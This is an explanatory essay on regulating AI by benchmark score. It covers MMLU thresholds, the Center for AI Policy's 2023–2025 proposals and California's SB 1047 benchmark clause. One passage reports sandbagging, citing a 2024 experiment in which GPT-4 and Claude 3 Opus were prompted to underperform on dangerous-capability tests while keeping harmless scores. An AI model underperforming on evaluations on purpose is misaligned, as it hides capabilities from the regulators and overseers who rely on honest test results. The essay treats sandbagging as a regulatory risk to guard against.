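# Regulating AI by Benchmark Score: The Risks of Using a Test as a Proxy for AGI

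## How a test score becomes a legal trigger, and how it can misfire

Benchmark-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) attaches legal duties or prohibitions to a model once it reaches a set score on a chosen benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The worry behind such rules is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, or about abilities that could cause severe harm. AGI has no agreed definition or test, so lawmakers who want to act on it need a proxy, something they can measure in place of what they cannot measure directly.

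One 2023 proposal would have required a licence for models scoring above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The European Union's AI Act relies first on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and then on benchmarks. Critics object that a score-based rule can block harmless, useful work while missing dangerous models. Defenders reply that every other trigger is also a proxy, and often a worse one.

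### The parts of a threshold rule

A legal trigger is the condition that brings a duty or prohibition into force. In a benchmark rule, it consists of a measure and a cut-off, the value at which the duty or prohibition takes effect. Drafters must also choose the legal consequence and decide who may update the rule.

A law that names a test does not fully define the measure, because a score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. The creators of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, gave their model a calculator. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends building the arithmetic into the benchmark itself, so that different testing setups do not produce different scores. A statute that named only GSM8K would let whoever ran the test decide whether to allow a calculator.

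The cut-off is often less precise than it looks. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all possible questions of some type correctly. On a test of 100 such questions, its score could fall anywhere between about 61% and 79% by chance. If the cut-off were 70%, whether the law applied would depend on which questions happened to be on the test. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles introducing language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

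The legal consequences of a test score range from having to file a report with a regulator, through outside audits and licences, to a ban on release or a halt to training. A legislature can write the test and the threshold score into statute, where only an amendment can change them, or let an agency set and update both. The EU took a version of the second approach. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI Act expects its Board and Scientific Panel to help develop benchmarks.

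### From a score to AGI, and from AGI to danger

The case for treating a test score as a warning of AGI runs in steps:

1. A model that scores above the cut-off has ability of roughly human breadth, and a model that scores below it does not.
2. A model with ability of that breadth is dangerous enough to warrant the legal consequence, and a model without it is not.
3. The law should therefore apply the consequence to models above the cut-off and leave the rest alone.

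Steps 1 and 2 can each fail in two directions. The rule produces false alarms, catching harmless models, if high scorers lack general ability or if generally able models are safe. It misses dangerous models if a generally able model scores low or if a narrow model is dangerous.

Much of the research on step 1 concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks. They describe an image model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy but had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains appeared in most of the positive training images. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by over 20%.

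*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that any dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context, so no dataset can stand for ability in general. The creators of the language benchmark GLUE, for example, gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed human performance on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". A law that treated human-level SuperGLUE scores as the sign of AGI would have been triggered that month. The paper sets AGI itself aside and discusses claims to general vision or general language understanding, but if no dataset can represent even one of those, a dataset for all intellectual tasks looks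 even less promising.

The review by Bean and colleagues suggests that the weakness is common. Most of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The sample consists of papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. The reviewers judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths but see a problem when readers extend its results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", and a legal rule that infers AGI from a maths score extends them much further.

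A test that starts out valid can stop being useful once it saturates, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index. The paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap (the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce) and calls the result R. The index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores converge. If the gap is half a point and its standard error is two points, R is 0.25 and the index is 0.94, which the paper labels very high. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

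Once a test is saturated, a regulator can't choose a cut-off that separates the most capable model from its nearest rivals. Keeping the questions secret may not help much, since Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, although their sample included only four private ones. They also stress that saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, it may mean that models have mastered the task. They advise benchmark creators to write down in advance when a test should be revised or retired, which bears directly on who holds the power to update a legal trigger.

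Goodhart's law describes a third way that scores can stop reflecting ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed the effect on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test in the style of the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

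Everyone in that market wants a high score, and inflated scores would give a regulator false alarms. A legal trigger adds a reason to want a low score. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. If a developer did the same to avoid needing a licence, the regulator would miss a model that the test would otherwise have caught. How often this would happen under a real law is unknown, and it would depend heavily on who ran the tests.

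Step 2, from AGI to danger, fails for different reasons. General ability may well make danger more likely, but it is neither necessary for danger nor enough to establish it. Chess programs beat the best grandmasters by searching enormous numbers of possible moves, without matching every part of human judgement about a position. A model might likewise become able to carry out serious cyberattacks while still failing at tasks that most people find easy, and a rule that covered only models with human breadth of ability would miss it. Conversely, a broadly able model that runs under tight security for a few vetted users may pose less danger than a narrower one that anybody can download and modify.

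### Counting false alarms and misses

A benchmark trigger can still be worth using even if the test is a flawed proxy, depending on how many errors it makes and how much harm each kind does. Suppose developers release 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a regulator can choose between two cut-offs on the same test. The lower cut-off flags 60 models, 8 of them dangerous, which makes 52 false alarms and 2 misses. The higher one flags 20 models, 5 of them dangerous, which makes 15 false alarms and 5 misses.

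If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the low cut-off does 52 + (2 × 99) = 250 units of harm and the high one does 15 + (5 × 99) = 510. If a miss does 5 units instead, the low cut-off does 62 and the high one 40. The table adds two options that need no test.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch no model | 0 | 10 | 50 | 990 |
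| High cut-off | 15 | 5 | 40 | 510 |
| Low cut-off | 52 | 2 | 62 | 250 |
| Catch every model | 190 | 0 | 190 | 190 |

The ranking of the two cut-offs flips when a miss is a little over 12 times as bad as a false alarm. In the last row, where a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, regulating every model does less harm than using the test. This holds whenever a miss is worse than 69 false alarms.

A general rule explains the pattern. Call the cost of a false alarm c_false, the cost of a miss c_miss, and the probability that a particular model is dangerous p. Catching the model wastes c_false if it is harmless, so the expected cost of catching it is (1 − p) × c_false. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_miss. Catching is the cheaper choice when

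(1 − p) × c_false < p × c_miss,

and rearranging gives

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula and credits the reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Doctors also use the formula. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This means he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as a needless biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 0.2.

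In the invented case, 5 of the 20 models above the high cut-off are dangerous, or 25%. Between the two cut-offs the share is 3 in 40, or 7.5%, and below the low one it is 2 in 140, about 1.4%. If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the law should catch any model whose probability of being dangerous exceeds 1/6, roughly 17%, and only the top group qualifies. If a miss is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%, and all three groups qualify.

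### Why the consequence matters as much as the score

The costs in the formula depend on which legal consequence the score triggers. A needless report takes up some staff time, while a needless halt may destroy a product or delay a medical tool that patients would have used. The cost of a miss also depends on the consequence, because it should count only the harm that the consequence would have prevented, and a report alone prevents less than a halt.

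In an invented example, a needless halt does 25 units of harm and a needless report does half a unit, while halting a dangerous model averts 100 units and reporting one averts 20. A halt is then justified when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 25/125, or 20%, and a report is justified when it exceeds 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. A model that scores between the two cut-offs has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, so it should be reported but not halted. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on a similar point, that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom may want 99% or better.

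Researchers already use benchmark scores as rough filters. Computer scientists who took part in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted public leaderboards but still used them as "weak priors" when deciding which models to examine more closely. A benchmark used to trigger a reporting duty needs to be about as reliable as one used for this filtering. Triggering a halt requires evidence closer to proof, and Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot currently be the only source of safety assurances, or even the main one.

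People who mainly fear misses can understand a test's limits and still accept a crude trigger. If they think one missed model could cause a catastrophe, they set c_miss very high, and the bar falls to 1% or lower. At that level, it hardly matters that the test measures AGI badly, so an opponent would do better to argue that false alarms do more harm, or that danger is less likely, than supporters assume.

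Sandbagging should worry this group more than poor construct validity does. If the developers of two of the eight dangerous models above the low cut-off got those models to score below it, misses would double to four. With each miss costed at 99, the total cost would rise from 250 to 448. The probabilities are also much less reliable than in medicine, where doctors can check a predicted risk against thousands of biopsies. Regulators have no comparable record of dangerous models, so p is largely a matter of judgement, and two people who agree on every cost may still choose different cut-offs.

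## The 2023 proposal to license models scoring above 70% on MMLU

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington, proposed requiring developers to get a federal licence to build what it called frontier AI. A model could meet that definition in several ways, including by scoring above 70% on MMLU. The group introduced itself on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and its executive director, Thomas Larsen, defended the cut-off against critics in the comments. Both sides gave reasons and figures, many of which can now be checked against later models.

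### What MMLU measures

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and virology. Each question has four options and the score is the share of correct answers, so guessing earns about 25%. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%.

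The test set has about 14,000 questions, so luck affects a score far less than it would on a test of 100. A model that would answer 70% of all such questions correctly will usually score within a point of 70%. Errors in the test are a bigger problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked thousands of questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the whole set contained a mistake, such as a wrong official answer or a second defensible one. In virology, which is relevant to the Center's worries about biological weapons, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty.

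The harness, the software that runs the test, can shift the score even further, so a statute would have to specify it too. In June 2023 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, explained why its leaderboard disagreed with published results. Meta's Llama 65B scored about 64% when the harness compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, and about 49% when it compared the probabilities of the full answers.

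### The limits in the draft

The draft would have required a licence for any model that crossed even one of its limits. Besides the MMLU score, it set limits on training data (1 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words), parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and training cost. In the thread under the Center for AI Policy's announcement, Larsen mentioned 70 billion parameters, while a commenter called Bleys mentioned 80 billion. Bleys also called $10 million a reasonable limit on training cost, but it is unclear whether that figure came from the draft.

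The Center claimed that its rules would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. One commenter answered that the token limit alone would cover nearly every language model from the previous six months, and listed Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder. The Center then reworded its claim to say that the rules would cover a few large laboratories "and people working with their models". Another commenter replied that this second group numbered many thousands, since developers had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 model more than 500,000 times.

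Larsen dropped the data criterion in response. He also promised to exempt existing open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. He said the Center planned to move to a tiered system, in which the lower tiers would require reporting but not a licence.

### Why Larsen chose 70%

The commenter 1a3orn asked what pros and cons had led to the choice of 70%. Larsen answered that the law needed some concrete definition, and that he did not think the limits picked out exactly the models capable of catastrophe. He thought existing models probably were not capable of it. He wanted a definition wide enough to give the licensing authority power over any model that might be. Because nobody can predict a model's exact abilities before training it, he accepted that the definition would also cover some harmless models.

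The 70% threshold came from Llama 2, a Meta model that scored 68.9% and that he considered the best open model at the time. He thought regulating weaker models was fairly unimportant, because anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2 instead. He also thought someone could plausibly develop a model above that level into something dangerous. Newer open models would probably appear before any law passed, he said, and the Center could then raise the threshold.

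When critics called 70% far too low, Larsen replied that the threshold marked where the government would be able to refuse a license, and that he had deliberately set it well before the point of catastrophe. Clearly safe models that technically met the definition would get a fast-track exemption. He also wanted to keep the power to stop the best open model from improving, because developers could build on it to get around any worldwide halt to AGI progress.

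Another commenter gave a better argument for low cut-offs than any of these. Suppose that a model trained with the methods of GPT-4's day becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP of training compute. If better methods halve the compute needed each year, an equally dangerous model will need about a thousandth as much after ten years (2^10 is 1,024), or about 10^24 FLOP. A limit that stays safe for a decade must therefore start low or fall over time. The commenter concluded that such a law would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years, and advised the Center, which had resisted this conclusion, to admit it.

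### The critics' case

Several people argued that 70% was the wrong threshold. One said it was about the level of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and thought that model was very far from posing a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI reported a score of 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Another person agreed about its abilities but saw perhaps a 5% chance that a model trained with only 1,000 times as much compute would pose such a risk. The two views are compatible, and the second is a better reason to watch much larger models than to license models at GPT-3.5's level.

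Bleys pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data, which costs far less than building one. Larsen's threshold was therefore higher than the score of the best open model as Meta released it, but lower than the scores of versions other people had already made. Licensing would also be hard to enforce for these versions, because someone can fine-tune a downloaded model on their own hardware without telling anyone.

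Bleys went further and argued that language models of the existing type could not plan or pursue objectives, so no amount of compute would make them an existential threat without a new design. That claim has held up much worse than the one about the cut-off, since developers now sell language models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

One critic searched Hugging Face for "Llama-2", found 3,276 models, and expected each of them to need government review. That count is the most repeated number in the dispute, but it is a poor measure of how many models the MMLU threshold would have covered. Llama 2 also came in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which scored well below 70%, and many uploads were copies in another file format. The proposal covered the whole family through its token limit, because Meta had trained every version on about 2 trillion tokens. Once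 Larsen dropped that limit and exempted existing open models, most of the 3,276 fell outside the proposal.

### The overloaded regulator

1a3orn's objection does not depend on the exact count. If a regulator that must approve thousands of models scrutinises each one, it obstructs harmless work and makes enemies until somebody abolishes it. If it approves nearly everything, it protects nobody. It might even make both mistakes at once, as 1a3orn thought the US Food and Drug Administration does by approving useless drugs and holding back safe, useful ones.

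The review workload depends mostly on how long each case takes. If a panel spent one working day on each of 3,276 models, 13 panels would be busy for a year. If a fast-track form took one official an hour, two people could handle all of them in a year. Larsen's defence assumes that each review takes an hour. But officials would need to know which models need an hour and which need a month, and they could not tell that from an MMLU score of 71%.

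1a3orn guessed that 99.99% of the regulator's cases would have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. By the formula in the previous section, catching a model is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. The strength of this objection depends on how much a false alarm costs. If it costs a developer $500 of paperwork, a miss has to cost only about $5 million, and the catastrophes that worry the Center would cost vastly more. If a false alarm means a delay that costs $1 million, a miss must cost about $10 billion, which many supporters would still accept.

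Rubber-stamping is a stronger objection to the proposal than this arithmetic. If tired officials approve the one dangerous application along with 9,999 harmless ones, the law prevents nothing and the money spent on paperwork is wasted. People will therefore be more willing to accept a wide definition if they expect the regulator to be quick and competent. Neither side in the thread offered much evidence about how well a US regulator would perform.

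1a3orn added that blocking safe models could make later models more dangerous. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that language models are among the safest ways to build capable agents. If so, restricting them would deprive researchers of systems that could strengthen computer security, watch for signs of malicious intent in other models and serve as subjects for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. A riskier kind of agent might then arrive when there are fewer defences against it. 1a3orn compared blocking safe models to environmentalists blocking nuclear power.

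One reply was that the same law would also catch the riskier agents. This is a fair point, but blocking a model later would not make up for research that nobody had done. The exemption for existing open models is a better answer to the objection, because researchers could have kept using Llama 2. However, they would still have had to wait for permission to study more capable models, whose failures they most need to understand.

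Another participant, Raemon, suspected that people were really divided over whether AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, rather than over any of these arguments. Raemon thought most of the critics did not believe it was, and so had no reason to accept even a well-run licensing office. 1a3orn partly agreed, but complained that advocates mentioned the side effects of their policies almost solely to play them down.

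### How long the line would have lasted

In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, an open model that scored just over 70% without outside fine-tuning. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, reached 70.6% in December. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported about 73% for the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and can run on a laptop.

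Even smaller models can pass under some conditions. Alibaba tested Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues' corrected set of questions. The model scored about 74% when it reasoned step by step before answering and about 64% when it answered directly.

Within two years, a fixed threshold of 70% would have covered hobbyists working with models that fit on a laptop. The fast-track exemption might have spared them a full review, but they would still have had to apply. This contradicts Larsen's claim that the proposal would spare the vast majority of developers outside the large laboratories.

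Larsen placed the line just above Llama 2 because stopping a model does little good if anyone can download an equally capable one. That reasoning has held up better than the line itself. It implies that the cut-off should rise whenever a better open model appears, and commenters suggested setting it as a percentage of the best current score, much as the EU's rules refer to the most advanced models. But this conflicts with his other aim of keeping the best open model from improving, because every rise in the cut-off gives up some of that control. Falcon, Mixtral and Qwen also came from outside the United States, so an American licence would not have stopped their release. Larsen would have had to choose between raising the line and restricting Americans from working with models that everyone else could use.

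The distinction between having authority over a model and forbidding it is also valid, but it supports his argument less than he wanted. A developer who must wait for official approval is under a temporary ban, even if approval is likely. As one commenter observed, requiring approval above a certain scale means banning everything at that scale except what the approval process allows. A rule requiring developers to notify the government, which could then intervene, would have fitted his argument better, and his planned lower tiers moved in that direction.

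The remaining reply is that Larsen deliberately set the line well before catastrophe. People have used freely available models at this level for about three years without any known catastrophe on the scale he feared, which is decent evidence that a 70% score alone signals very little danger. The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because thousands of fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 are closer to one experiment than to thousands. It also doesn't show where the line should have been. Larsen was right that a regulator needs authority before the danger arrives, but a test that a laptop model can pass doesn't help the regulator judge how far off the danger is.

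### The bills of 2024 and 2025

The Center published a full model bill in April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. No single MMLU score decided who needed permission any more. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through it section by section and described four levels of concern:

- **Low concern:** the developer used less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run. These models faced no restrictions.
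- **Medium concern:** the developer used at least 10^24 FLOP, and the model did not meet the criteria for a higher level. The developer had to register a training plan and test the model every month.
- **High concern:** the model had an ability that could pose major security risks, or was at or very near the frontier of AI development. The bill required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment.
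- **Extremely high concern:** the new agency would have 12 months to define this level and 30 months to set the requirements for deployment.

The bill now used benchmarks at the second step. A medium-concern model that reached 80% on any listed test became high concern, and its developer had to stop training and report to the agency. This fixed a practical flaw in the 2023 draft, because a developer cannot know a model's score before training it but can estimate the compute in advance and test the model during training. Part of the problem remained, since the registration plan also had to include final benchmark scores, and thezvi found it odd to ask for those before training had begun.

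The bill's compute threshold, 10^24 FLOP, was close to the old threshold. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter per token. For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. For Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens, it gives roughly 8.6 × 10^23. The bill would therefore not have covered Qwen3-4B, which can run on a laptop, although the 2023 draft would have. Even so, thezvi, who supported much of the bill, thought 10^24 was too low.

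The fast track became a form of less than two pages. Examples of what should qualify included self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generators. thezvi objected that a system's underlying abilities matter more than its intended use. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, raised a similar concern that a developer might train a powerful model for a narrow purpose, such as predicting supply and demand, and end up with broad abilities. Ordinary applications would go to a random panel of three judges, who would have 60 days to decide. The time limit addresses the fear of endless delay, but thezvi noticed that the drafters had already allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet it.

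The bill also made sandbagging a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year in jail. thezvi wanted it to be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application. The bill required the agency to review the thresholds for high concern every year and correct any that were inadequate. thezvi wanted the agency to also check whether each threshold was still necessary. The history of the 70% line supports this, since a review limited to gaps in coverage would never have removed a cut-off that had come to catch harmless models.

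The Center for AI Policy (2025) described a much narrower scope in its release for the Responsible AI Act of 2025. The bill exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, a hundred times the figure Bleys had thought reasonable, and those making narrow AI with limited applications. All other developers would need independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards were adequate before a federal office issued a permit to deploy. The spending threshold is similar to the developer-size rules that California later adopted.

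| Version | What brought a model or developer in | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft | Any one of: over 70% on MMLU, or limits on training data (later dropped), parameters and training cost | Federal licence |
| 2024 bill | 10^24 FLOP, then 80% on a listed benchmark, a dangerous ability or near-frontier ability | Registration and monthly tests, then permits |
| 2025 bill | At least $1 billion spent on training general-purpose AI | Independent audit and permit before deployment |

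The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) conceded that the bill was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but called it something like the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The $1 billion exemption is hard to reconcile with that claim. It removes nearly all the false alarms that critics complained about in 2023, but if better methods keep making training cheaper, a developer could eventually build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion without a permit.

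## California: from a benchmark clause to rules for large developers

Cheaper training also worried the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024. Early versions addressed this with benchmarks but didn't specify a test or a score. In June Wiener replaced the benchmarks with a criterion based on training cost, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California and New York have since passed laws that impose their strictest duties on large companies.

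### The benchmark clause

The 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed duties on the developers of "covered models". A model qualified if its training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold in the Center for AI Policy's bill of the same month. It also qualified if its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least about as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Performance was to be measured by "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of the leading models.

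Wiener explained the compute figure in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the bill's April hearing. The largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 FLOP. Safety tests suggested that these models showed warning signs but did not yet have hazardous abilities, so he wanted developers to test anything much larger before deploying it. The committee added that the benchmark clause was there in case developers learned to get the same performance from less compute, because the 10^26 limit would then soon miss models as powerful as those it was meant to cover.

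The most important words in that clause were "in 2024", which fixed the standard of performance at that year's level. Suppose that better methods halve the compute a developer needs each year, as in the example from the 2023 thread. Matching a 2024 model of 10^26 FLOP would then take a quarter as much compute in 2026 and a sixteenth in 2028, and the clause would have covered the matching model in both years. Without those two words, a developer in 2028 would have compared its model with a 10^26 FLOP model trained by 2028 methods. Only a model of about that size would have matched it, so the clause would have added almost nothing to the compute limit.

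The March text also had "in 2024" in the compute test, so a literal reader could have concluded that the limit applied only to models trained that year. The committee described this as leftover wording, and the April text removed it from that test.

The clause tied its standard to 2024, when the model it described may not have existed yet. If the largest models had used about 10^25 FLOP, developers would have had to estimate how well a model trained with ten times as much compute would have scored. The clause also did not require that model to be well trained. One trained with 10^26 FLOP on poor data would set a much lower bar than the best model that 2024 methods could produce.

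### What a developer had to certify

Before training a covered model, its developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The developer had to allow a safety margin and consider how others might modify the model after training. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

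A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but first had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a detailed safety protocol. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination.

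The bill also used benchmarks to exempt models from its duties. A developer could clear a model before training if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a comparison model and would have no greater general capability. The comparison model had to be either already cleared or outside the law and "manifestly" lacking hazardous capabilities. Only the developers of the most capable models would then have needed to argue for safety from scratch.

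This was a sensible way to limit false alarms, but the word "all" made it fragile. If a weaker model has a 90% chance of scoring below the comparison model on each of 20 benchmarks, and the results are independent, its chance of scoring lower on all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Most such models would fail the test because of at least one lucky result. Real benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the problem, and comparing average scores would have reduced it further.

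The exemption could also have applied to dangerous models. A large model trained mainly on biological data might score below an ordinary chatbot on every general benchmark and still give more help with a pathogen. As worded, the clause seems to have let the developer exempt such a model by comparing it with the chatbot.

On 16 April, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional by changing "shall determine" to "may determine". Developers could then skip the determination and accept the full duties.

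### Which benchmarks, and who decides

The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would determine which benchmarks were "commonly used". The text did not specify this. Each developer would have had to judge its own model first, and if the Attorney General disagreed, a court might have had to decide. Wiener promised the committee that he would clarify which models the law would include in future.

Whether the clause covered a model could have depended on the choice of test. The committee gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, and their developers had reported MMLU scores between about 86% and 90% for the strongest versions. Because some of MMLU's questions contain errors, a model with ten times the compute could hardly have scored much higher. Existing models therefore already performed similarly on MMLU to the hypothetical model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the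 clause might have covered new models of their size. On a much harder test, the hypothetical model could have scored far higher, and the clause would not have covered those new models.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition gave little certainty and would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that equating size with risk made the bill too broad and too narrow, since a small malicious model could be more dangerous than a large, responsibly built one. In response to the first complaint, the committee conceded that the clause lacked clarity. Its response to the second was weaker, because commonly used benchmarks of general performance cannot reveal malicious design any better than compute can.

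The coalition also objected that developers had to judge a model before it existed. It called this a "catch-22", because a developer could not establish safety without testing the model, could not test it without training it, and could not train it without establishing safety. The committee replied that developers could train a model without first establishing its safety. The bill required them to consider whether they could determine that a model was safe, and those who could not, which the committee expected to be most developers, were allowed to train it under safeguards.

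That reply refutes the claim that the bill would have stopped frontier training, but the forecasting problem remains. Wiener himself noted that average performance follows training compute predictably, while performance on any single task is harder to predict. The benchmark clause relied mainly on the average, so a rough forecast might have been enough to decide whether a model was covered, but the exemption required developers to forecast performance on every benchmark, under threat of a perjury charge.

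### Cost replaces the benchmarks

On 5 June the California Legislature struck out the benchmark clause. A covered model now had to be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute, costing more than $100 million at average market prices. The dollar threshold would rise with inflation from 2026.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that critics had feared the old clause would gradually cover smaller developers. Wiener said the change would focus the bill on well-resourced developers and leave start-ups "free to innovate without any new burdens". The price of compute is also easier to check than a forecast of benchmark scores, because the developer knows how much compute it plans to use and cloud companies publish what they charge.

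thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that a law that used to get stronger over time would now get weaker. He cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP already cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. As compute became cheaper, $100 million would buy more than 10^26 FLOP, and the real threshold would rise.

A hypothetical example shows how far the rules would diverge. It assumes that 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million in 2024, that the price of compute halves every two years, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every year, and that there is no inflation.

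| Rule | Smallest training run covered in 2024 (FLOP) | In 2026 | In 2028 | Price of that run in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, or performance equal to it in 2024 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^26 FLOP only | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | $100 million |

By 2028 a developer could use 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model and stay just under the cost limit. With training methods 16 times as efficient as in 2024, that would be equivalent to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2024, or 64 times the level at which the benchmark clause would have applied.

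The first row also supports the critics. A start-up or a university laboratory might well find $1.6 million for a training run, so the benchmark clause would eventually have covered developers whom Wiener said he wanted to leave alone. thezvi replied that a developer behind the frontier could claim the limited duty exemption by pointing out that a stronger model had already been cleared. If this had worked as he described, developers covered unnecessarily would have had to do little more than file a form, and the case for the wider rule would have been strong. Much depended on whether developers would have dared to certify a forecast on every benchmark.

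thezvi also thought that the amendment might change little in practice. The biggest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, and anyone who spent less would usually be behind them. This holds as long as dangerous abilities first appear in the most expensive models. It does not help with a smaller developer who finds a better method, or who trains a model for a dangerous speciality.

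Two weeks later, the exemption was also being removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists" and quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 objection with approval. The committee also reasoned that the bill treated all models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. But some models above any threshold will be harmless. The new cost test excluded cheap models, but developers of expensive ones could no longer avoid the full duties by showing that their models were safe.

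The Assembly committee recognized that its compute threshold could be too high or too low. It thought a 10^25 FLOP model might one day be able to cause critical harm, and that 10^26 FLOP models might prove harmless and overload the regulator with paperwork. It therefore let the Frontier Model Division revise the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost minimum. If cheaper compute brought dangerous models below that minimum, the legislature would have had to amend the law to cover them.

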